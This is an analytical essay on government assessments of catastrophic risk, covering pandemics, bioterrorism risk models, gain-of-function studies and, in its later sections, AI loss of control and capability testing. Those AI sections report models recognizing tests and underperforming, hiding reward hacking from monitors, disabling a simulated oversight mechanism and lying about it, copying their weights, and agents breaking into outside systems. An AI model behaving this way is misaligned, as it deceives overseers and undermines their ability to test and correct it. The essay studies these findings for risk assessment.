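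The ratings elsewhere in the assessment imply that unaligned AI and intentional pandemics belong in the same part of the chart, with global consequences and poor evidence. Natural pandemics also have global consequences, but the evidence about them is better. The positions on the chart are qualitative, and neither axis shows likelihood or the number of deaths. Readers can therefore use the chart to see which dangers scientists understand poorly, but not to decide which to deal with first.

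The chart is meant to guide the choice of response, and the assessment's recommendations are similar. The assessment advises governments to develop plans where the evidence is adequate, fund research where more of it could reduce the uncertainty, and adapt their planning where more research could not. This approach suits natural pandemics, for which health ministries already have plans they can improve. For unaligned AI or an engineered pathogen, however, the most convincing evidence might be the disaster itself. Governments could wait a long time for adequate evidence, and the recommendations do not specify how much is adequate.

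### After publication

By October 2026, FEMA did not appear to have published the annex that the Act requires, held the national exercise or responded to the assessment. Officials may have done some of this work without announcing it. FEMA's own future has also been uncertain. In January 2025, on the fourth day of his second term, President Trump called for dissolving FEMA in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). His administration later dismantled most of the US Agency for International Development, another partner that the Act names.

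The assessment seems to have drawn little public reaction, either in Congress or among specialists. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. was one of the few to discuss it soon after publication. In *Global Existential Risks* (2024), he called some of its conclusions important and one surprising.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, found in a case study of the United States that the homeland security agencies have no unified process for assessing emerging risks and do not connect their findings directly to planning, policy and budgets. The Act deals with the first problem for one group of dangers but does little about the second, because Congress ordered an assessment and a strategy without requiring any department to change its spending as a result.

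In *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, the Federation of American Scientists urged lawmakers to consider next steps while they were still working out the details of an earlier bill. One such step under the final Act is to repeat the assessment every ten years. That interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes, whose yearly risk hardly changes, but too long for AI. The current AI chapter cites GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as an example of a large language model, and the next assessment is not due until December 2033.

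## How governments assess natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks

Willis and colleagues covered natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks in a single chapter. Specialist agencies usually study them separately because the evidence differs. Analysts can count past natural outbreaks to estimate how often to expect another. For accidents, they can examine a laboratory's equipment, procedures and record of mistakes. An attack depends on the attacker's decisions, which may change after the attacker sees the defences. The methods used for each source of risk give results in different units, so officials cannot add them up to find the total risk from disease.

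### Natural outbreaks in the British health assessment

On 11 June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency published its first overall comparison of the infectious diseases and other health threats it protects the public against. The *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2026) covers 22 risks: 19 infections, extreme heat, extreme cold and a winter in which several illnesses peak at once. Its method is much the same as that of the National Risk Register, with a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk and a five-year horizon.

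British government analysts estimate the likelihood of an outbreak from past outbreaks in Britain and abroad, mathematical models, expert opinion, and defences that exist or are in development, such as a new vaccine. When they have only an analyst's judgement, they can convert it into a probability using the British intelligence community's standard scale.

The historical record helps most with influenza, where it is a reasonable guide to how often pandemics happen. UKHSA counts four influenza pandemics in the past hundred years, and at that rate the chance of another within five years is about 18 per cent. The record is a poor guide to how bad the worst might be, because none of the four killed anything close to 840,000 people in Britain, the death toll in the national register's scenario.

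The two highest-ranked risks are an influenza pandemic and a new coronavirus pandemic. UKHSA adapted the influenza scenario from the national register and kept its rates of illness and hospital treatment. The disease comes in several waves over two years, and a quarter of the hospital patients, or 335,000 people, need the highest level of critical care. The pandemic costs the economy £1.9 trillion, and children miss 270 million days of school. UKHSA's description does not include a death toll.

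In the coronavirus scenario, there are 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year. Its assumptions are less pessimistic than those of the influenza scenario. The influenza virus spreads through the population before anyone can stop it, whereas vaccination, testing and social distancing help to slow the coronavirus. UKHSA also assumes that scientists will develop a vaccine and doctors will begin using it in about three months, which is a strange assumption for a worst case because nobody has yet managed it. In the Covid-19 pandemic, about eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first dose in the British vaccination programme.

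UKHSA calculates overall impact by averaging deaths with many other measures, including illness, hospital demand and lost schooling. Its top band for deaths starts at 5,001, higher than the national register's, and likewise has no upper limit. In the winter scenario, 60,000 more people die than usual, about twelve times that threshold, yet the overall impact is only "significant", one level below the top. The same event could rank higher in the national register, where the most severe consequences largely determine the score. Averaging is suitable for planning hospital services, but it can give too little weight to deaths, which matter most in a study of catastrophe.

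UKHSA concludes that respiratory infections are the greatest threat to the country's health security. This is probably right, but the assessment supports it less strongly than the ranking suggests. The analysts wrote pandemic scenarios only for respiratory diseases, and they acknowledge that this may have skewed the results. Their avian influenza scenario is a smaller outbreak, which kills 500 of the 2,000 people infected before health services bring it under control.

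None of the scenarios involves a deliberate release or an escape from a laboratory. The only laboratory infection in the document is a British case of Ebola from 1976, which UKHSA mentions as background. UKHSA also decided against assessing "Disease X", a name for an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious international outbreak. It expects such a disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios, but it did not think its method suitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. The method does have that limit, so a government cannot use the assessment to prepare for a new engineered pathogen, which would be hypothetical until somebody released it.

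In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *First health security risk assessment highlights risk of respiratory pandemic and AMR* (2026), Mark DasGupta of the Pharmacists' Defence Association argued that, besides recognizing a risk, the country needed to have well-supported services in place before a crisis began.

### Attacks as a tree of probabilities

In April 2004 a presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, so that the government could decide which defences to pay for. DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, to produce the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the work was complete by the end of January 2006, and the report followed in October. The report was secret, but DHS later declassified parts of it so that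 outside scientists could publish a review.

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how the method worked. Its five authors had all served on the committee that reviewed the method. The analysts drew an event tree, a diagram that starts with a terrorist group's decision to attack and branches at every later step. For instance, the group picks a target and a pathogen, then either obtains the pathogen or fails to. Each branch has a probability, and each complete path through the tree is one scenario.

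To find the risk, the analysts multiply along each path and then add up the paths:

Expected harm per year = attacks per year × the sum, over all scenarios, of (chance of each step, multiplied together × harm)

Dozens of specialists in biological weapons supplied the probabilities. For contagious diseases, computer models estimated the harm by moving people between four groups: susceptible, exposed, infected, and recovered or dead. The result was a ranking of 28 agents, 27 natural and one engineered.

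This invented example uses the same arithmetic. Suppose the chance of an attack each year is 1 per cent. Attackers choose agent A 80 per cent of the time, and an attack with it succeeds half the time. They choose agent B 20 per cent of the time, and an attack with it succeeds a quarter of the time. A successful attack with either agent kills 10,000 people. Agent A accounts for 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 40 expected deaths a year, and agent B for 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 10,000 = 5.

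For the same money, the government can either buy a vaccine that prevents 90 per cent of deaths from agent A or improve hospitals enough to halve deaths from both agents.

| Situation | Expected deaths a year from A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Vaccine, and attackers choose as before | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Vaccine, and all attackers switch to B | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Better hospitals, and attackers choose as before | 20 | 2.5 | 22.5 |

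If attackers keep choosing as before, the vaccine is the better purchase, because it saves 36 lives a year and the hospitals save 22.5. But attackers who know about the vaccine have good reason to switch to agent B, because an attempt with agent A would now kill 500 people on average, compared with 2,500 for agent B. If they all switch, the vaccine saves only 20 lives a year, and the hospitals become slightly better value. Choosing the hospitals instead would give attackers no new reason to switch, because agent A would remain the deadlier choice.

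This was the committee's main objection. Parnell and colleagues criticise the experts for judging terrorists' choices as they would judge the chance of an earthquake or a reactor failure. Unlike earthquakes, terrorists can change their plans in response to defences. A ranking of agents that ignores this could lead the government to spend most of its money on the highest-ranked agents and so push attackers towards lower-ranked ones.

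The paper also uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an analogy. Experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its using planes as weapons. The product of the two, multiplied by the number of deaths, would have seemed insignificant. This part of the argument is less convincing. Any one path through a large tree should have a small probability because there are many others, and the total can still be large. Problems arise when someone considers a single path on its own or treats the probabilities as fixed.

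The committee proposed three alternatives. DHS could keep a similar tree but model both the terrorists' and the government's moves as decisions. It could use a model in which the government invests in defences, attackers see them and respond, and the government then reacts using those defences. Or it could use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does. In all three, analysts would calculate which attack best served the terrorists' aims instead of asking experts which attack was likely.

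That calculation has its own weakness, because analysts have to assume they know what the attackers want and that the attackers choose well. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological weapons in the early 1990s but caused no known casualties with them. It killed about 20 people with the nerve agent sarin instead. The cult changed its methods, as the committee would expect, but it also wasted years on weapons it could not make work. Parnell and colleagues suggest running several models and comparing them. This is probably the best answer, since a choice that looks good under all of them does not depend on one theory of how terrorists think.

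The National Research Council committee's full report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), also lists mathematical and statistical mistakes that corrupted results. The disease models needed more detailed information than doctors had for any of the 28 agents, so the analysts filled the gaps with broad assumptions, and the results looked more precise than they were. Officials also found it hard to change a scenario or test a defence, although the assessment's purpose was to choose defences. The committee concluded unanimously that DHS should not base later assessments on the method or extend it to chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks.

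DHS chose to revise the assessment rather than replace it. DHS (2008) had already written a technical review of the committee's draft, and when the final report came out in September 2008, the department promised to include "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later two-yearly updates. That left DHS to decide which recommendations qualified. By then it had finished a 2008 edition with several additions and refinements, but Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of these would have changed the committee's judgement. There is little public evidence of how DHS has modelled attackers since, so outsiders cannot tell whether its later rankings still treat attackers' choices as fixed.

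### Accidents and gain-of-function research

The most detailed government study of laboratory accidents came out of a dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Much of this work is uncontroversial, but some experiments could make a virus more dangerous to people. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such research on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, according to the January 2016 minutes of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB 2016). The National Institutes of Health then commissioned the independent study from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. In a draft report, NSABB (2016) describes its role as advising on the study's design and then recommending how the government should judge proposed experiments.

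Gryphon had eight months for its study of gain-of-function research. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), a summary by the study's leader, describes three parts. One estimated the risk of accidents quantitatively. Another assessed theft, sabotage and the misuse of published results, partly quantitatively and partly qualitatively. The third examined the benefits of the research and whether scientists could get them in safer ways.

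For accidents, the team defined risk as the product of three things:

- the probability that someone becomes infected outside the laboratory's containment
- the probability that the resulting outbreak escapes local control
- the consequences of a global outbreak.

The team estimated the probability of an infection using fault trees, which are event trees in reverse. They worked backwards from the infection through the combinations of broken equipment and human error that could cause it. They then ran the calculation many times with different plausible values to see how much the answer varied. They used separate models to estimate how the infection would spread through the community and, if nobody stopped it, around the world.

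Casagrande reports that even with the most contagious influenza viruses, only a small minority of laboratory accidents would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become a pandemic. Precautions make laboratory infections much less likely. An infection with pandemic influenza was about a tenth as likely (7 to 15 per cent in most simulations) as one with seasonal influenza, which scientists handle under looser rules.

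A member of the public secretly infected by a thief would be much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected laboratory worker, who has medical monitoring and can isolate if ill. In his study of theft, Casagrande calculated that one such infection every 50 to 200 years would be enough to match the risk from accidental infections at their historical rate. This is a break-even point, not a forecast of how often thefts will happen. After considering past incidents, he concluded that governments should give security as much attention as safety.

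These are mostly comparisons, which limits their use. The team set out to measure how much modifying a virus changes the risk of working with it. It did not estimate the absolute chance of a laboratory pandemic, because nobody had collected enough basic data on how accidents happen. Suppose an experiment makes a pandemic ten times as likely. A government might reasonably allow it if the original chance was one in a billion a year, but hardly anyone would if it was one in a thousand. A comparison can help a safety officer choose between two experiments, but a minister deciding whether to fund either needs at least a rough absolute figure.

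The team filled some gaps by interviewing the scientists who did the work, since only they knew details such as how often they ran an experiment and how much virus they used. But those scientists had a stake in the result, because the government had stopped their funding. There may have been no better source, but an independent record of accidents would have been more persuasive.

Critics had little time to check any of this before the board met on 7 January 2016. Lynn Klotz, a scientist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, had less than a month to comment on a report of about a thousand pages, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) covers only the chapter on accidents. He thought it would be nearly impossible for anyone to follow the whole analysis in detail by the deadline. Scientists and officials had another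 chance to discuss the study at a symposium in March, which the National Academies' *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) summarizes. Even so, a few weeks is very little time to review the evidence for a decision about possible pandemics, and a mistake in any of the three terms would carry through to the final product.

### Ranking what synthetic biology makes possible

Both American studies started from particular agents. That is difficult when biologists can alter an organism or design parts of a new one, so the Department of Defense asked the National Academies for a way to assess abilities instead. In National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a committee set out four factors:

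| Factor | What assessors consider |
|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | How well the technique works and how easily people can get it |
| Usability as a weapon | Whether the result could cause serious harm in an attack |
| Requirements of actors | The skill, money and organization an attacker would need |
| Potential for mitigation | Whether others could prevent, detect or respond to the attack |

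The committee used the four factors to rank possible abilities by level of concern. Re-creating known dangerous viruses was in the top group. Creating entirely new pathogens ranked much lower because of serious scientific obstacles. The committee called the ranking a "snapshot in time". It is relative and includes no probabilities or numbers of deaths.

This approach avoids the false precision of the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment and lets readers see why each ability is ranked where it is. But there is no formula for combining the four factors, so two specialists could agree on all of them and still rank the abilities differently if one cared more about how easy an attack was and the other about how much harm it could do. An ability that is very difficult today but could be disastrous in twenty years will tend to rank low, and the ability to engineer a pathogen that could threaten civilization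 roughly fits that description.

The committee partly made up for this with a table of the obstacles and the scientific advances that could remove them. Officials can watch for those advances and revise the ranking without waiting for an attack. The committee expected commercial demand to drive some of the advances, so those may happen even if no one is seeking a weapon. Eight years later, officials should treat the 2018 ranking as out of date until someone has checked it against the table.

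The committee also warned that the lists of dangerous organisms the government uses to control possession would not be enough. A list works for organisms that regulators already know about, but it does less to stop somebody who makes something that is not on it.

### The biotechnology commission and competition with China

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in its defence act for the 2022 financial year. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), four of the twelve commissioners were members of Congress, and their final report contained 49 recommendations. The commission had to review advances in biotechnology and advise on what American security required, a much broader task than assessing outbreaks.

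NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) presents falling behind China as the main danger. The executive summary opens with an imaginary crisis over Taiwan in which Chinese leaders withhold a cancer drug from American patients. Engineered pathogens come up a page later, in a list of questions about what Chinese leadership in biotechnology would mean. The commissioners ask what would happen to global security if an adversary made such pathogens and used them against the United States, but do not estimate the likelihood of such an attack or its possible death toll.

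The commissioners write that they have "every reason to believe" that the Chinese Communist Party will weaponize biotechnology. They then cite genetic surveillance of the Uyghurs, a Chinese scientist who produced genetically modified babies, and plans to use biotechnology to strengthen soldiers. None of this is evidence of a programme to build pathogens. The commissioners also reviewed classified material, so they may have known more than they could publish.

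The NSCEB's chapter on safety is more useful for assessing outbreaks. It argues that the government relies on blunt tools, mainly pauses in research and lists of dangerous organisms, and does not routinely evaluate whether they work, so it does not know how much they improve safety or how much useful research they prevent. The commission also says that many of the responsible agencies regard biosafety and biosecurity as marginal to their main work. If it is right, no one will collect the data that Gryphon lacked in 2016 unless doing so becomes a priority.

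### Where extinction would fit

None of these five assessments estimates the chance that a disease could end humanity. The National Research Council's committee used the strongest language about scale, warning in 2008 that a pandemic started by terrorists could cause "millions of casualties". Casagrande found that one combination of changes to influenza could produce a virus with a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. But the comparison was with viruses such as the 1918 influenza, which did not come close to killing everyone.

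An event tree could include extinction without changing the arithmetic, but the result would depend entirely on a probability that analysts could not get from past attacks or from a panel of weapons experts.

The National Academies' table of obstacles would be easier to adapt, because it does not need a probability. A committee could ask which scientific advances anyone would need to make a pathogen that threatened human survival, and which of them had already happened. It would have to keep much of the answer secret, because a list of the missing steps would also help an attacker. The 2018 committee had a narrower task. Its sponsor wanted to know about threats to American citizens and military personnel, so it was reasonable to rank the re-creation of known viruses above pathogens that nobody yet knew how to make.

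## How governments assess catastrophic risk from AI

Analysts who study disease can count past pandemics and laboratory infections. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so governments first asked experts for their opinions and later began running their own tests of AI systems. Britain has published a good deal of both kinds of work.

### The British papers of 2023

On 25 October 2023, a week before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, a discussion paper with two annexes. The main paper surveys existing research and does not represent government policy. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such warnings.

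Officials describe two ways people might lose control of AI. In one, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions because AI systems are cheaper or better at making them, until taking them back becomes impractical. In the other, an AI system acts to increase its own influence. The system would need a disposition to do this, which could come from a malicious instruction or an unintended goal, and enough ability to succeed while people tried to stop it.

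In 2023 the UK government found early signs of some of these abilities, such as manipulating people, but thought them too weak to pose a significant risk. No system could yet copy itself and keep running on the internet without human help. Officials called a catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed". They considered the "overarching risk" to be that people would lose trust in AI and permanently miss its benefits. This is closer to the second half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk, a permanent loss of potential, than to extinction.

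The Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) discusses existential risk at greater length. The office consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 and concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems, though many experts thought it highly unlikely. A year later, RAND's team wrote that there was inadequate evidence that AI would lead to global catastrophic risks. The two statements are compatible but give opposite impressions, and the choice between them depends on who should bear the burden of proof.

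The Government Office for Science lists three possible routes to catastrophe:

- A system that can improve itself pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and nobody can correct it or switch it off.
- One company gets so far ahead that many essential services depend on its model, which then fails.
- People gradually come to depend on systems they do not understand and cannot remove.

It also lists abilities that would make such outcomes more likely if AI systems had them: acting autonomously, evading shutdown or oversight, cooperating with other AI systems, distinguishing tests from real use, and improving themselves. This list has probably been more useful than the conclusion because researchers could design tests for these abilities, although there was no agreed way to measure them at the time.

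Officials were wary of numerical forecasts, which they thought could draw on too narrow a group of experts and overlook regulation and public attitudes. Some experts they consulted predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive on dates ranging from 2025 to 2070, while others said it would never arrive. The Government Office for Science therefore wrote five scenarios for 2030, combining different assumptions about capability, access, safety, use and international politics. It left out new government interventions so that readers could test their own policies against each scenario, and as a result none of the five is benign.

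In the fourth scenario, a company launches a system it describes as AGI. The system passes its safety checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it is safe or is hiding something because it recognizes the tests. Officials set it shortly before 2030, but researchers were reporting a milder version of the problem by 2025.

### What officials expected by 2025

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* names no author, but its sources include intelligence assessments. It covers a much shorter period than Annex A and makes firmer predictions. It also defines each term of likelihood as a percentage range: "remote chance" means 0–5 per cent, "highly unlikely" 10–20 per cent, "unlikely" 25–35 per cent, "realistic possibility" 40–50 per cent, and so on up to "almost certain" at 95–100 per cent. In the 1950s, Sherman Kent wanted American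 analysts to use a similar scale.

Readers can check many of its predictions against the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review evidence published before December 2025.

| Possible development | Chance implied by Annex B | Situation at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI slows down | 25–35% | It had not; systems improved in mathematics, coding and autonomous work |
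| Open-source models overtake the best commercial ones | 10–20% | They had not |
| AI fully automates computer hacking | 25–35% | It had not, but criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their attacks |
| Unanticipated threats emerge | 95–100% | Almost impossible to get wrong |
| Political risks become as serious as digital ones | No percentage; the annex says they will | Doubtful; people had used AI for manipulation, but not widely |

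The first three predictions held up, but this is weak evidence that the percentages were right. Even if the chances were exactly 30, 15 and 30 per cent, and the events were independent, there was only a 42 per cent chance that none of them would happen. A proper check would need dozens of predictions, with clearer dates from the UK government. The annex refers both to "the next 18 months", which ended in April 2025, and to "2025", which could mean the start or the end of the year.

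The prediction about hacking was right as worded but easy to misread. A company that took "unlikely" to mean "safe to ignore" would have ignored a roughly one-in-three chance. Officials also described AI's ability to find software vulnerabilities as much less mature than its other uses in hacking. Bengio and colleagues report that in one later competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

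Annex B does not discuss existential risk, but its scale also makes Annex A harder to interpret. On that scale, the existential threat that Annex A calls "highly unlikely" would have a 10–20 per cent chance of happening, which would be extremely alarming. The Government Office for Science probably did not mean this, because it also says many experts consider the likelihood "very low". But the government published the two annexes together, and a minister who read both could reasonably have been confused.

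### Gladstone AI's report for the State Department

In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, a US State Department bureau that works on weapons proliferation invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on the technology, won the $250,000 contract, according to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. It delivered the 247-page report in February 2024.

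The executive summary of *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) warns that people could use AI as a weapon, and that developers could lose control of a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The report defines catastrophic risk to include events up to human extinction. It also warns that advanced AI could destabilize the world much as nuclear weapons did, and calls for urgent government action.

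The authors spent thirteen months on the work and spoke to more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, AI companies, cloud providers and safety organizations. These conversations were a good way to learn what insiders feared, and Time reported that many safety workers at leading laboratories were worried about their employers' incentives. But they were not a survey, and the executive summary omits how many people expected a catastrophe and how the authors chose whom to approach. For its opening claim about catastrophic risks, it cites an earlier report by the same authors, a theoretical paper, a social media post about malware, and Senate testimony by the head of Anthropic, none of which measures how likely a catastrophe is.

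Harris and colleagues admit that the timescale and degree of risk are "highly uncertain". They propose a quantity that regulators could try to control, the "breakout timeline", instead of estimating a probability. The breakout timeline is the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that matched the best existing one. They give the example of rules under which matching GPT-4 would take at least 18 months, even under worst-case assumptions. Officials could use the measure to tell how long they had to respond, but not whether the resulting system would be dangerous.

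Most of the published criticism was about tone or politics. Joel Meyer had created the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security and was by then an executive at a company that sells AI software. He called the extinction risk "quite alarmist" in Nextgov's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study* (2024), but accepted that people might lose control of future systems. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, found both "a lot of hype" and "a lot of real-world threats", according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024).

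Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Time that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the report's proposal to outlaw training AI with more than a set amount of computing power. He may well have been right, but his objection was about politics, not about how dangerous AI was. A better criticism is that the people who wrote the report had an interest in the outcome. They recommended heavy spending on educating officials about AI, which was their company's business. One of them, Mark Beall, left to start a political fundraising group for AI safety, which launched on the day the report came out. Their warnings could still be correct, but these interests give readers more reason to want evidence that other people can check.

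The State Department did not endorse the report, though news outlets called it "government-commissioned" in their headlines. The report carries a disclaimer similar to the one on RAND's assessment.

### From a threat model to a test

Capability testing produces evidence that others can, in principle, check. Testers start with a threat model, which describes how a particular harm might occur. They identify the abilities an AI system would need at each stage, design tasks that test them, and record how often the system succeeds. Assessors then consider what the results imply about the harm.

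In one threat model for loss of control, an AI system copies itself to computers its developers do not manage. To do this, it would need its own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), computing power, and a way to keep running. Testers can set a separate task for obtaining each of these inside a closed environment. The same approach works for other abilities that Bengio and colleagues list as relevant, such as planning, persuasion and deception.

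Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. For the first two years it shared the results mainly with the government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published the full *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Models completed just over 10 per cent of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50 per cent on average by late 2025. In some areas of testing, performance was doubling every eight months.

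Success rates on the institute's self-replication tasks rose even faster, from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. In 2023 officials could say that no system was able to replicate on its own, but by 2025 results varied by task. Bengio and colleagues report that, in the institute's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did well on tasks involved in obtaining computing power but were less consistent on others. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use, for example.

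A model that can do something in a test may not do it unprompted. The AI Security Institute had not yet seen evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) also stresses that the tests were controlled and did not involve real-world use.

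Test scores can understate or overstate what a model can do. A low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability because, as the UK government warned in 2023, the model may do better after the test, when somebody finds a better prompt or connects it to new tools. But Bengio and colleagues find that test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real tasks are messier. For instance, a test environment may have no alert staff and no unexpected faults.

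### Why a score is not a probability of catastrophe

A 60 per cent success rate on self-replication tasks does not mean a 60 per cent chance that a model could replicate. If replication required 20 tasks, a model that always completed 12 and always failed the other 8 would score 60 per cent but could never complete the whole process on its own. To judge the danger, an assessor would need to know which tasks the model failed and whether anything else, such as help from a person, could make up for those failures.

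Testers need long exercises as well as short ones, because a small improvement on individual steps could turn a model that almost always fails a long task into one that usually completes it. The institute also uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of success at every step and cannot retry, it will complete all 32 steps in about 3 attempts out of 100. At 99 per cent, it will do so in about 72 out of 100. Real models can often retry, and some steps are much harder than others, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

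Even a perfect measure of an AI system's ability would cover only part of the risk. For a catastrophe to happen, the system would also have to use that ability harmfully where it could do great damage, and people would have to fail to stop it. Suppose the yearly chance that a capable system tries to escape control is between 0.1 and 10 per cent, and the chance that nobody stops it is in the same range. The yearly chance that a capable system tries to escape and nobody stops it is then between one in a million and one in a hundred. If the chance that a system is capable rose from 5 to 60 per cent, the risk would be twelve times as high, but it would still be uncertain by a factor of ten thousand because of the other two numbers.

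The numbers are also connected. A more capable system might be harder to stop, and companies would probably give it more important work, but a company might also add safeguards after a worrying test result. The institute's results are therefore better evidence that a particular danger is becoming more feasible than of any specific increase in the likelihood of catastrophe. A government can still use them by deciding in advance that a certain score will trigger stricter controls.

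### When a model can recognize a test

Testers increasingly face a problem similar to that of the bioterrorism analysts in the previous section, because the model they are assessing may respond to the assessment. Bengio and colleagues report that it became more common during 2025 for models to distinguish tests from real use. They quote written reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model that mentions the possibility of a test. In some experiments, models also scored lower on ability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

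Tests that find nothing can greatly change an assessor's conclusions. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a harmful tendency. A set of tests has a 90 per cent chance of revealing the tendency if it exists, and never raises a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the assessor can lower the estimate to about 1 per cent.

If a model with the tendency recognizes the tests 80 per cent of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the tests have only an 18 per cent chance of revealing the tendency. If they find nothing, the assessor learns very little, because the estimated probability that the model has the tendency falls only to about 8 per cent.

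Test awareness is less of a problem for evidence that a model can do something, because a model that completes a difficult cyber task has the ability whether or not it recognized the test. Bad behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. A model might act differently because it treated an artificial situation as a game or puzzle, in which case the test could make it look more dangerous than it is.

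Models also find unintended shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In an early case in 2017, a robot hand only appeared to grasp a ball. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers have designed tests to detect and reduce such behaviour but have not eliminated it. When training penalizes reward hacking, some models produce outputs that hide it from monitoring, so an assessor who sees fewer problems after such training cannot be sure that fewer exist.

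### The International AI Safety Report on loss of control

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is the second edition of the shared scientific assessment of AI that governments requested at the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and an advisory panel with members nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations gave technical feedback. Bengio chaired the report, and the writers had full control of the content. Britain's AI Security Institute provided part of the secretariat. The report has more official support than Gladstone's, but it does not represent any government's position, because the governments involved have not endorsed its conclusions.

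Bengio and colleagues define loss of control narrowly, counting only cases in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. They concentrate on systems that actively undermine control. They discuss the gradual handover of decisions to AI mostly in a separate section on human autonomy, although British officials had treated it as a form of loss of control in 2023. This division makes loss of control easier to test for, but it could lead readers to underestimate the gradual handover, for which there is no obvious test.

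For a loss of control to happen, they argue, three conditions would have to come together.

| Condition | Meaning | Evidence before December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system can undermine human control | Early signs in laboratories, but systems failed at long tasks and could not combine the necessary abilities reliably |
| Propensity | The system tends to use those abilities harmfully | Some unwanted behaviour in tests and in use; unclear whether it would develop into something worse |
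| Opportunity | People deploy the system where it has the access and permission to do harm | Depends on companies and governments, which competition may push towards weaker safeguards |

In one laboratory study, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one experiment, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. Researchers set up these situations to see whether such behaviour was possible, so the results do not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. According to Bengio and colleagues, the models that behaved in these ways usually made basic mistakes or were caught.

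They conclude that current systems do not pose an immediate risk of loss of control, though the relevant abilities are improving. They cite research showing that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, their conclusion will date quickly, since it describes the systems of 2025.

Some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will use it. This is more helpful than only reporting the disagreement, because new evidence could settle some of these questions separately. For example, a sceptic who thinks AI will never be capable enough should pay attention to test results, but one who thinks monitoring will catch any problem has less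 reason to change their mind because of them.

A minister cannot tell from this account whether the experts are evenly divided or one side is a small minority. The writers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI's capabilities, so they could also have asked for probabilities of loss of control. They may have decided that such estimates would look more reliable than they were. Still, an anonymous poll of the contributors would have shown how opinion was distributed, which is a separate question from how likely loss of control is.

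Bengio and colleagues describe the policy problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. They say that loss of control might require substantial preparation despite the uncertainty. They also acknowledge that nobody has established how capable or badly behaved a model would have to be before a government should require safeguards.

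### Incidents outside the laboratory

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which AI agents went beyond the limits of a test and broke into other organizations' computers. These incidents give assessors a new kind of evidence alongside expert opinion and test scores. A real break-in is stronger evidence of capability than success in a simulation, because the agent overcame defences that nobody had built for an experiment.

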